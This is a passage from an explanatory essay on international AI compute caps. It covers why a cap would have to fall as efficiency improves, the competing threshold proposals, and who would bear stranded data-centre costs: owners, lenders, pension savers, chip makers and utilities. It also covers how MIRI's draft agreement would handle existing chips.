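# Who loses when compute limits fall: stranded data centres, compensation and the consent of leading powers

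## Compute caps, and why they would have to fall

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that firms or states may use to build or run artificial intelligence (AI). Existing laws that refer to computing power, such as the European Union's AI Act, use it to identify models that face extra duties, whereas a cap forbids anything above the limit. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such caps since 2023, usually as part of a worldwide agreement to keep anyone from building AI that humans could not control.

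In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use computing power as a proxy for a model's abilities, which they say they would prefer to limit directly. Nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training the model, but a developer can calculate in advance how much computation the training will take. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds humans at every mental task.

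### Chips, data centres and the two jobs they do

AI models run on specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, measured by computing capacity, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading ones. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025.

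A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 at about $34,000, performs up to roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Analysts measure other chips against it, so a mixed stock of chips with the combined speed of 1,000 H100s counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents.

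An AI data centre is a group of buildings that house these chips and their power supply, cooling and cabling. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven running constantly, so the largest sites need as much electricity as a city.

The chips are used for both training and inference. Training creates a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers over weeks until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. The same chip can usually do either, but training needs far more chips working together. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a leading training run uses 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run a copy of the resulting model. Most proposals therefore target training, because inspectors would have a limited number of large sites to watch and people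 could keep using existing models.

### Three rules that share a name

Writers use "compute cap" for three rules that affect data centre owners quite differently. The cluster that the company xAI used to train its model Grok 4 is a convenient test case. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cluster at about 100,000 H100-equivalents and the training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

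A training-run cap limits the total number of operations used to train one model. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, the Grok 4 cluster running at full speed would reach it in under three hours. xAI would not have to shut down any chips, because it could still use all of them for inference or for many small training runs. But the cap would waste the fast network that lets 100,000 chips work on a single job, and it would idle any chips that the owner bought for training and cannot use to serve paying customers.

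A stock cap limits how much hardware an owner may have, whatever they use it for. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), an earlier paper on how caps affect research, gives the example of a limit of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, which allows an owner five H100s. A university laboratory with one standard eight-chip server would have to switch off or part with three chips. xAI would have to do the same with all but five of its 100,000. A production quota, one of the tools included in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), is gentler because it slows the arrival of new chips without affecting existing ones.

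A use restriction regulates what a cluster is used to compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way to enforce it. Engineers would divide a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links out of it. The slow links can carry the text of a model's answers but not the constant stream of updates that training across groups requires. The Grok 4 cluster would become about 780 such groups, all still in use, with only the cabling between them idle. The owner fares far worse if inspectors do not trust this method. As a last resort, Barnett's 2026 paper would have states power off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, which would leave the whole cluster idle.

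Real proposals combine these rules. A training-run cap has little effect unless somebody checks what the chips are doing, so proposals for one usually include a use restriction, and some also limit the speed of a cluster.

### The efficiency argument

A fixed cap weakens over time because developers get more from the same amount of compute as they find better algorithms and, at least as important, better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models that took the same amount of training compute, and gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than its predecessor GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge. If governments banned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP because they feared what such a run would produce today, a developer could legally build the same thing a few years later with a tenth of the operations.

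Barnett concludes in *The Closing Window* that regulators must lower the compute threshold once a dangerous model can be trained below it. The paper also concludes that they must inspect smaller clusters, because as the compute needed shrinks, a small cluster outside the monitored data centres becomes enough to train such a model.

How quickly the caps would have to fall is uncertain. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall about threefold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability and estimated about sixfold, though the estimate ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold depending on which family of models was used for calibration. In the 2026 essay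 on software progress, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the requirement halves every two months, while Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only a 1.6-fold fall each year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay the same.

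These rates compound, so the disagreement matters a great deal after only three years. The table shows how far a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to keep the same capability out of reach. The last column shows how long the largest run still allowed would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Under the starting cap, it would take two years. All the times assume that the chips run at full speed, which real clusters do not reach.

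| Yearly fall in operations needed | Total fall over three years | Cap after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4-fold | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 months |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 10²¹ FLOP | 18 hours |
| 60-fold | 216,000-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 5 minutes |

The limit on unmonitored clusters shrinks in proportion. If it falls threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s becomes about 0.6 of one H100 by the end of the third year, and inspectors would have to account for individual chips. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous on this path, and they consider monitoring them morally undesirable. They therefore propose restricting research into better algorithms as well, so that the cap doesn't have to fall as far.

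There is good reason to doubt that the old rates would continue under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach also co-wrote, traces most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help mainly in large training runs. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, the Transformer's advantage over the older design was about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at thirty times that size. If efficiency grows because runs grow, a cap that stops runs from growing would also prevent some of the efficiency gains, and regulators could lower the cap more slowly. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion depends on extending the curve another five orders of magnitude. Gains from better data would also probably continue under a cap.

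The 2025 paper by Barnett points the other way. It lists 36 innovations used to train two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that researchers could have developed about half of them even under a limit of eight H100s. That count gives every innovation equal weight, so it doesn't show whether that half includes the ones that mattered most. Taken together, the evidence suggests that a cap would very likely have to fall, but it gives almost no guidance on how fast. Nobody could therefore write a reliable schedule of reductions into a treaty, and a data centre owner who accepted the first limit would be accepting later ones without knowing what they were.

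### The thresholds on offer

The idea of a cap that governments regularly revise goes back to 2023, when Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty to ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. States would have met at least once a year to review the number, and Miotti and Wasil acknowledged that dangerous systems would need less computing power over time. A related paper, *Taking control* (2023), made a new international body responsible for revisions. The draft treaty is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil could still write that the vast majority of AI development needed far less than 10²⁴ FLOP, but Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded that level by mid-2025.

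*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight more recent proposals. Four of them specify thresholds: the two agreements already introduced, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The conversions into H100s are approximate.

| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Training runs licensed or monitored above | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
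|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of existing models) | 10²² FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the 10²⁵ in the second row only as an example of the figures in circulation. Even so, the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Grok 4 would have been well under a limit of 10²⁷, but a limit of 10²⁴ would have ruled out both Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3, a much cheaper Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the operations needed for a given capability fall tenfold a year, a cap that starts at 10²⁷ has to fall by the same factor, to 10²⁴, after three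 years to keep restricting that capability.

Delay has a similar effect. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continues while the cap for a given capability falls threefold a year, the ratio of the largest runs to that cap will grow fifteenfold for each year without an agreement.

Two of the four proposals clearly provide for lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect innovation to make any fixed threshold obsolete and want an expert panel to revise it regularly, for example whenever a new model matches an earlier one's test results with less compute. Scher and colleagues set their initial threshold low to leave a margin for progress, and they let the head of a technical body change it immediately in an emergency. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the United States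 and China both approve it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that any compute limit would need to be lowered, and they say lower limits are harder to enforce because satellites can usually identify a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment, while 100 fit inside a shipping container.

### Four terms for what follows

A *stranded asset* is one that loses its value before the end of its expected life because rules or markets have changed. The usual example is a coal plant that the law closes fifteen years into a forty-year life. Chips are a less familiar case because they age quickly. Epoch AI finds that leading designs drop out of frontier training about four years after release anyway, so a cap takes away only what is left of that time. The buildings and grid connections around the chips last longer.

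*Grandfathering* means exempting what already exists from a new rule, or allocating rights in proportion to what each party held in the past. The second form needs a baseline, the past date or quantity from which officials calculate the shares, and each party has an interest in choosing one that gives it a larger share. Grandfathering protects an owner less under a falling cap than under a fixed one, because the amount a guaranteed share represents falls with the total.

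A *buyback* is a payment to an owner for giving up, closing or destroying an asset. Governments have used buybacks for fishing boats and firearms. A buyback can be voluntary, in which case the price must be high enough for the owner to accept, or it can accompany a closure that the law requires.

The political scientist George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) defines a *veto player* as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as veto players become more numerous and their preferences move further apart. The United States and China would both be veto players under the MIRI draft, and their chips would give them much the same power over any other worldwide cap. A falling cap strengthens that power, because the countries with the most to lose have to consent when the agreement begins and may have to consent again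 at each reduction. Governments have had to settle who must give up what, and on what terms, in comparable bargains over warships, refrigerants and power stations.

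## How much would be lost, and by whom

Any bargain over compute would start from what the owners have already spent, most of it very recently. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft's combined spending on buildings and equipment at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. Most of this money goes into AI, though about a third of Amazon's spending in the quarter went to businesses other than its cloud division.

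The same companies have signed contracts for capacity that does not exist yet. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Bloomberg tally of future payments promised by the four and Oracle, another large cloud company. The total includes $1.3 trillion for leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion for other orders. Each company reports these commitments differently, and some of the commitments have nothing to do with data centres. A cap could still hurt the companies as much through these commitments as through their hardware, because a tenant who cannot use a building generally still owes the rent.

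### Who owns the chips

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts the American share in 2025 at around 75% and the European Union's at less than 5%.

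The Chinese figure is the least certain. Epoch AI put China's share of the capacity in large clusters at 15% in May 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because so little is public. Smuggling also makes the chips harder to count. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Those chips arrived in breach of American export rules, so their owners would have good reason not to declare them to an inspector, even if that were the only way to claim compensation.

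Ownership by company is just as lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their chips from companies like these, although both are interested in owning some. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

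### How quickly the assets age

Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, and the number of years affects how much of that cost a cap can strand. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors in October 2026 that servers and networking equipment generally last six years and data centres seven to 40 years. In that quarter, 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and 35% went to data centres.

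Suppose that a company divides $100 million in the same way and that its buildings last 25 years. After three years it has yet to recover half the cost of the servers, $32.5 million, and about $31 million of the cost of the buildings. After six years it has recovered the full cost of the servers, but nearly $27 million remains on the buildings. A cap imposed late in the chips' life therefore strands mostly halls, cooling plant and grid connections. Some of these have other uses. A power station can supply a town, for example, but few tenants other than AI companies need a hall with liquid cooling for thousands of chips.

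Chips still earn money after they leave frontier training, which leading designs do after about four years. An H100 costs more to rent now than it did several years ago, according to rental data in CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank. Meta has decided to run some of its older data centres for longer because it cannot buy new servers fast enough. Accounting lives of six years are reasonable while this shortage lasts, but a cap could end the shortage or make it worse, depending on the type of cap.

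The loss also depends heavily on whether a government acts before or after the chips arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre, a large site but too small for frontier training, and valued it at about $10 billion over its life. Opening it a year late would cost the owner about $550 million. This loss is fairly modest because the chips, which make up most of the cost, are delivered at the end of construction. At full capacity, the centre brings in nearly $200 million a month, so switching it off for its first full year would cost up to $2.4 billion in revenue. The chips would keep ageing during that time, and the owner would save little except electricity.

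### Sunk cost, forgone profit and strategic lead

Sunk cost is money that the owner has spent and can no longer earn back. An accountant can estimate it from invoices and a few assumptions about useful life, so it is the easiest loss to put in a claim.

Forgone profit is what the owner would have earned beyond recovering the sunk cost. It depends on a forecast, and forecasts of AI revenue differ enormously. Adding the fall in a data centre's sale price to the sunk cost would count some of the loss twice, because the price of a working data centre already reflects everything the buyer expects it to earn.

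A strategic lead is the advantage a state gains over its rivals by having more compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries hosting the data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it, and they fear that authoritarian governments would use a lead for repression at home and military dominance abroad. Owners can lose a great deal of money without their state losing any of this advantage. If the United States and China each switched off half their chips, both would bear a cost, but the ratio between them would stay the same. A cap would also make a lead less valuable. If no state may train a more capable model, extra chips can only run more copies of the permitted models. That is still an advantage in an economy or army that uses AI heavily, but a smaller one than being first to a new capability.

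### Calculating the sunk cost

The calculation goes through an owner's purchases year by year:

Loss = sum over purchase years of (cost × share of life left × share of use forbidden) − resale or reuse value

If a company bought $100 billion of chips two years ago and expects them to last five years, three-fifths of their life remains and the company still has $60 billion to earn back. A cap that forbids half of what it does with the chips would put $30 billion at risk. If the company can use the idled capacity for other work worth $10 billion, it would lose $20 billion.

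If all four of Fitzgerald's companies divide their spending as Alphabet does, they will have spent about $475 billion on servers and networking in 2026 and $255 billion on data centres. At the end of the year those servers will be six months old on average, with about $435 billion of their cost still to recover. Servers bought in 2024, when the four companies spent around $250 billion in total, will have only about $95 billion left to recover. A complete and permanent shutdown on 31 December 2026 would therefore strand nearly $700 billion from that year's purchases alone. This estimate is rough, and too high for AI alone because it includes ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's other businesses, but it shows how much of the loss would come from the newest purchases.

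A training-run cap would forbid much less. Epoch AI points out that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers, and those developers use part of their share for inference. The forbidden share of the world's fleet is therefore likely well under half today. If it were one-fifth, the $435 billion would fall to $87 billion before any reuse. Epoch AI expects that the leading developers may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would raise the figure. A precise estimate would require a breakdown of compute by use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is a first attempt at one for five large developers.

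The last term in the formula, reuse, depends on prices that the cap would change. A training-run cap would release many training chips for inference at once, lowering rental prices for every owner, including those who had never trained a large model. A stock cap would raise rental prices, because customers would compete for fewer chips, and owners would earn extra profit that economists call a scarcity rent. If a cap halved the number of chips and the rental price of the remainder doubled, owners as a group would lose no income, and their customers would pay for the cap. Governments could also create some reuse value by taking over idle centres for public purposes.

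#### A falling cap against an ageing fleet

A falling cap on the stock of chips strands less capacity than it removes, because some of the chips would have worn out anyway. Suppose an owner has bought the same number of chips every year and each chip lasts five years. If the owner stops buying, one-fifth of the original fleet retires each year, leaving 80% after one year, 60% after two and 40% after three. If the cap falls by two-thirds each year, to match the threefold yearly efficiency gain that Scher and colleagues use, it allows 33%, 11% and 4% of the original fleet in those years. The working chips in excess of the cap are the idle capacity.

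If purchases doubled every year before the cap, the fleet is much younger. The five years of purchases are in the ratio 1:2:4:8:16, so only one chip in 31 retires in the first year and about 97% remain.

| Share of the original fleet | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed by the cap | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| Surviving, steady purchases | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Idle, steady purchases | 47% | 49% | 36% |
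| Surviving, doubling purchases | 97% | 90% | 77% |
| Idle, doubling purchases | 63% | 79% | 74% |

Some differences look one point off because of rounding. The percentages are shares of the number of chips, and the share of money lost is smaller because an owner would switch off the oldest chips first. With steady purchases, the 47% of the fleet that goes idle after the first cut has unrecovered costs equal to 16% of the whole fleet's purchase price. By the end of the third year, the cuts have stranded about 30% of that price. For the young fleet, the stranded share is 37% after the first cut and 53% by the end of the third year.

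The real fleet resembles the young one. The four companies' spending rose 84% in a year, and computing capacity has grown faster than spending because each new chip does more. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If purchases had grown at that rate for five years, more than 99% of the capacity would still be running after a year without replacements, so natural retirement would at first spare today's owners almost nothing. Retirement alone could meet only a much gentler cap, for instance one that fell by a fifth of the original fleet each year after a period of flat purchases.

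### Three ways to cut three unequal states

The choice of rule can matter more than the size of the worldwide cut. Suppose three states hold 75, 15 and 10 units of computing capacity, roughly the shares of the United States, China and everyone else in May 2025. If each unit were 1% of the world's stock, it would equal about 171,000 H100s.

One possible rule would limit every state to 15 units. Another would require every state to give up half its capacity. A third, a training-run cap, would move the chips used for large training runs to other work. In the table, those chips are assumed to be a fifth of each state's capacity.

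| | State with 75 | State with 15 | State with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling: units given up | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional halving: units given up | 37.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Training-run cap: units moved to other work | 15 | 3 | 2 |

The equal ceiling leaves 40 units running worldwide and the halving leaves 50, so the two rules reduce the total by similar amounts. But the largest state would much prefer the halving. Under the ceiling, it loses four-fifths of its capacity and its entire lead over the second state, which loses nothing, while the third state could add five units. Under the halving, it loses half its capacity and still has five times as much as the second state. The smaller states prefer the ceiling, because the halving makes them give up capacity to address a problem that they may feel they did little to create.

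All three states lose least under the training-run cap. If the other work earns half as much as training did, the largest state loses the equivalent of 7.5 units, an eighth of what it would lose under the ceiling. It also keeps a fivefold advantage in inference. But assuming that the cap forbids a fifth of each state's computing probably understates the largest state's loss. American companies train most of the biggest models, so the forbidden share would realistically be higher for the United States than for the others.

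### What investors might lose in a pause

These calculations leave out forgone profit, which could be far larger. In 2026 McCluskey, an investor, modelled a pause to learn how it would affect a portfolio and how much political opposition it would meet. In this scenario governments decide in late 2027 to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028 an international agency restricts all data centres above a certain power for two years. Spending on training falls by 90%, AI progress slows fivefold and other high-performance computing slows by 15%. Afterwards governments keep some regulation, and AI improves at half the rate it would have without any.

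In the median case, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, immediately falls by 27.8%, a loss of $20 trillion. That is ten times what Fitzgerald's four companies have ever invested. AI developers lose 69% of their value, chip companies 56%, firms that sell AI applications 44% and cloud companies 34%. McCluskey expects frightened investors to sell everything, so companies outside AI also lose 12%, but they recover almost completely within a year. The chip companies and AI developers barely recover, and the index as a whole is still down 17.6%.

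McCluskey then varied the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption, from lowest to highest setting | Fall in S&P 500 | Fall in cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| How much economic growth depends on AI | 22.5% to 31.8% | 26.8% to 40.4% |
| How much of AI's value needs new training runs | 22.2% to 31.2% | 26.3% to 38.9% |
| How strict regulation is after the pause | 24.5% to 30.3% | 29.5% to 37.7% |
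| Growth of compute, from 40% to 80% a year | 24.1% to 30.8% | 29.0% to 38.4% |
| Length of the pause, from one to four years | 27.5% to 29.6% | 33.7% to 36.7% |
| How much easily automated work remains | 27.1% to 28.4% | 33.2% to 34.9% |

Setting the first two assumptions both low or both high widens the range for the index to 18.9–35.9%. Quadrupling the length of the pause adds only about two percentage points to investors' losses, whereas stricter rules afterwards add nearly six. So the model mainly measures what happens if investors conclude that AI will grow more slowly for good. A pause that everyone believed to be temporary might do much less damage.

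The result also depends on a very high forecast of AI revenue. Without a pause, AI revenue in the model grows from $570 billion in 2026 to about $200 trillion in 2040, which is more than the whole world economy produces today. With a pause, it reaches $26 trillion. McCluskey describes the forecast as a guess at what investors will believe in 2028, after AI has surprised them, and concedes that some of the assumptions are fairly arbitrary. The model also implies a loss of $840 trillion for the AI sector, which cannot be a loss in today's share prices because all the companies in the model are worth $72 trillion before the pause. The model's ranking of sectors by loss is more believable than the 27.8% figure.

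One reader also objected that McCluskey had confused the stock market with the economy. Investors who leave AI put their money into the next-best industry, and several older growth stocks had fallen while AI stocks rose, so some of the loss would be a transfer. The lasting loss, in this reader's view, is slower productivity growth, which share prices measure badly. Another reader thought that the model neglected politics. This reader argued that AI companies can justify their valuations only by replacing human labour on a huge scale, and that people who expected to lose their jobs would hardly regret the lost profits. McCluskey does expect job losses to build support for a strong pause, and investors to apply moderate pressure to weaken it. Neither objection reduces the shareholders' loss, but both are reasons not to treat it as the loss to society.

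### Where the losses end up

If a compute cap left chips idle, the company that owns them often wouldn't be the one to lose money. Many large data centres run on take-or-pay contracts, typically for five years, under which the customer pays for the capacity even if it goes unused. If a cap forbade the customer's training runs, who lost money would depend on whether the contract excused payment after a change in the law. If it did, the cloud company would lose the income. Otherwise, the AI developer would have to keep paying for the idle chips.

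Few AI developers could do that for long. Myers West told a United States Senate committee, in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, that OpenAI had made over $1 trillion in deals with chip and computing companies, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. OpenAI can pay only if its revenue keeps growing very fast. Some of its suppliers also invest in it or have agreements with one another, so a default would spread. The largest cloud companies have other businesses to support them, but less spare cash than before. Fitzgerald calculates that the free cash flow of the four largest (the money left after running costs and investment) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year.

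Lenders are taking on more of the risk as cash runs short. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts over $7 trillion of AI debt by 2029, up from hundreds of billions in 2024 and 2025. That would make AI debt the largest American market for debt secured on assets other than mortgages. A loan typically covers 70–80% of the chips' value. If a company borrows $75 million against a $100 million cluster and a cap immediately reduces the cluster's value to $40 million, the company loses its own $25 million and its lenders can be $35 million short.

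Lenders ask for a project to generate at least 1.3 times the cash it needs for interest and repayments, a margin that disappears if cash falls by 23%. Most lenders also want a large company to guarantee the income, and Nvidia has begun to provide this guarantee for smaller cloud companies that cannot find another guarantor. In an illustrative contract from Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia promises to rent a chip for an average of $2.36 an hour over six years, when the market price for a six-year rental is about $4. If a cap on training runs flooded the inference market with chips and rents fell by more than about 40%, Nvidia would have to pay for computing that nobody else wanted while its sales of new chips were collapsing.

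Losses from a cap imposed a few years ago would have fallen mainly on the shareholders of some very profitable companies, but by 2029 they would also fall on banks and private credit funds, because technology companies are borrowing more. In 2025 the big technology companies issued $121 billion of new debt, according to Myers West, who cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of over $500 billion in AI debt worldwide for 2026. Myers West warns that nobody can see all of this exposure, because technology companies increasingly borrow through separate legal entities whose debts don't appear on the companies' balance sheets.

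Pension savers are exposed through both the shares and the loans. A pension fund that tracks the S&P 500 owns shares in all the large listed technology companies, whether or not its managers believe in AI. In McCluskey's model, AI-related companies make up just over half of the total value before the pause. Pension funds that also lend through private credit are more exposed. Pension fund members would lose savings without having chosen to invest in a data centre, and only part of any payment to chip owners would reach them.

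Chip manufacturers would lose future orders, which the formula for sunk cost leaves out. These manufacturers include TSMC and the three companies that dominate computer memory, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A new factory takes two to four years to build, so they must invest long before they know what customers will want. According to CNAS, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said that misjudging AI demand would be a "big disaster" for the company. The manufacturers' home states would suffer too, and not in proportion to their own compute. In public sources, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI cluster operating in South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix are based. A buyback of existing chips would give the country almost nothing, although a cap would damage one of its most important export industries.

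Losses reach electricity customers last, and these customers are the least likely to have a contract that protects them. Utilities build lines and power stations for data centres and recover the cost over decades, far longer than a chip lasts. If a large site stops buying power, the utility has to collect the remaining cost from its other customers unless the data centre's owner guaranteed the payments. Those customers might also gain for a while from cheaper power, because a large buyer has gone. Which effect is larger depends on how much the utility has already built and whether anyone else nearby wants the electricity.

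## What three proposals would do with chips already built

Governments that agreed on a cap would still have to decide what to do with the chips companies already own, equivalent to about 17 million H100s. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would keep most of these chips running under inspection. Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), would let the United States and China keep adding chips, but in places where neither could keep the new ones if the deal collapsed. Other campaigners want governments to destroy the chips and dismantle the factories that make them.

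### MIRI's draft: keep the chips, end large training

Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Chips with that much capacity cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners of anything larger, such as three standard eight-chip servers in one building, would have to house it in a facility open to international inspectors. Each state would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into such facilities and submit a register of every chip, with serial numbers where they exist. An appendix allows up to two years for finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, so Scher and colleagues presumably don't expect everyone to meet the 120-day deadline.

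Owners would keep legal title to their chips, but the disruption would depend on the size of the cluster. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it is, once engineers had added cameras and other security equipment. A laboratory with 200 chips would have to send them to a larger site and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't consider this a heavy burden, because many companies already rent computing from the cloud. The laboratory would still have an empty server room and a cooling system it no longer needs.

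Finished AI models, and the chips that run them, would hold their value best. Companies could keep selling access to models above the training limit if they had finished them before the agreement, but they could do little further training on them. This is a form of grandfathering, since a newcomer could not legally train an equivalent model. A company with one of the best models would also no longer have to pay for a successor.

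Equipment for large training runs would lose the most value. Inspectors could slow the chips themselves as well as the links between them, which would make permitted work more expensive too. Some training clusters might be put to new uses, because the agreement's technical body could allow large runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Chips would also be harder to sell, because owners would need approval for every transfer and would be unlikely to get it for a buyer in a state outside the agreement. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

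Chip designers and manufacturers would suffer lasting damage. The draft bans research into faster or more efficient AI chips, and it lets the United States and China jointly limit yearly production to replacements and a modest expansion. The same rules could help companies that already own chips, such as cloud providers, because chips lose value largely when better ones come onto the market, and the agreement would prevent that. Rental prices might fall at first as chips once used for training moved to inference, then recover as demand grew while supply stayed nearly fixed.

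All of this assumes inspectors can tell permitted work from forbidden training. Where they can't, the owner must switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass remote monitoring on today's hardware, so the chips would need constant on-site inspection or would have to stay off until better technology exists. They expect the ideal technology to take two to five years to develop and another one or two to retrofit, although weaker versions might be ready within months.

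If servers last six years, each year of a shutdown would waste about $79 billion of what Fitzgerald's four companies are spending on servers in 2026, and three years would waste half of that spending. The loss might be smaller, because idle chips hardly wear out and nobody would be selling better ones, but the companies would still owe their lenders interest.

### Who would be paid under the draft

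None of the draft's fifteen articles obliges a government to compensate chip owners. The United States and China would fund the agreement's regular budget, but the articles create no compensation fund. In an accompanying note on the rules for moving chips, Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use, if it paid appropriate compensation. They also describe "Storage and Compensation Programs" in an appendix on finding hidden chips. Under these programs, a government might buy chips outright, or let owners keep them and offer cheap electricity to those who moved them to a monitored site. It might also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody could repair them in secret.

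These programmes are meant to draw out hardware that officials would struggle to find. Scher and colleagues rate them very useful in a domestic search for clusters of 16 or 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000. They do not rate the programmes for clusters of 10,000 or more, which officials could find anyway through sales records and satellites. The money would therefore go to owners who could hide their chips rather than to those who lost the most. xAI could not hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, so it would have nothing to offer in return for a payment and would depend on whatever its national courts awarded.

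Continued ownership would also depend on the state remaining a member. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either make all its larger clusters and advanced chip-making equipment permanently unusable or send them abroad to a place that the United States and China had approved. The draft offers nothing in return. A country without data centres would lose almost nothing by leaving, whereas the United States would lose about three-quarters of the world's AI compute.

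A powerful state might expel the inspectors and start training. Running at full speed, the Grok 4 cluster could repeat its own training run in about two months. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying chips and factories would provide a much longer warning, because a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they believe inspectors can track chips and check their use, and because existing AI services are valuable. They also think letting states keep their chips would give them a reason to join. They concede that even this milder agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets" and give up the American lead in AI, but they don't estimate those costs.

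### Plan A: keep building, within the rival's reach

The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo and best known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Its new scenario describes, year by year, how American and Chinese action could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction.

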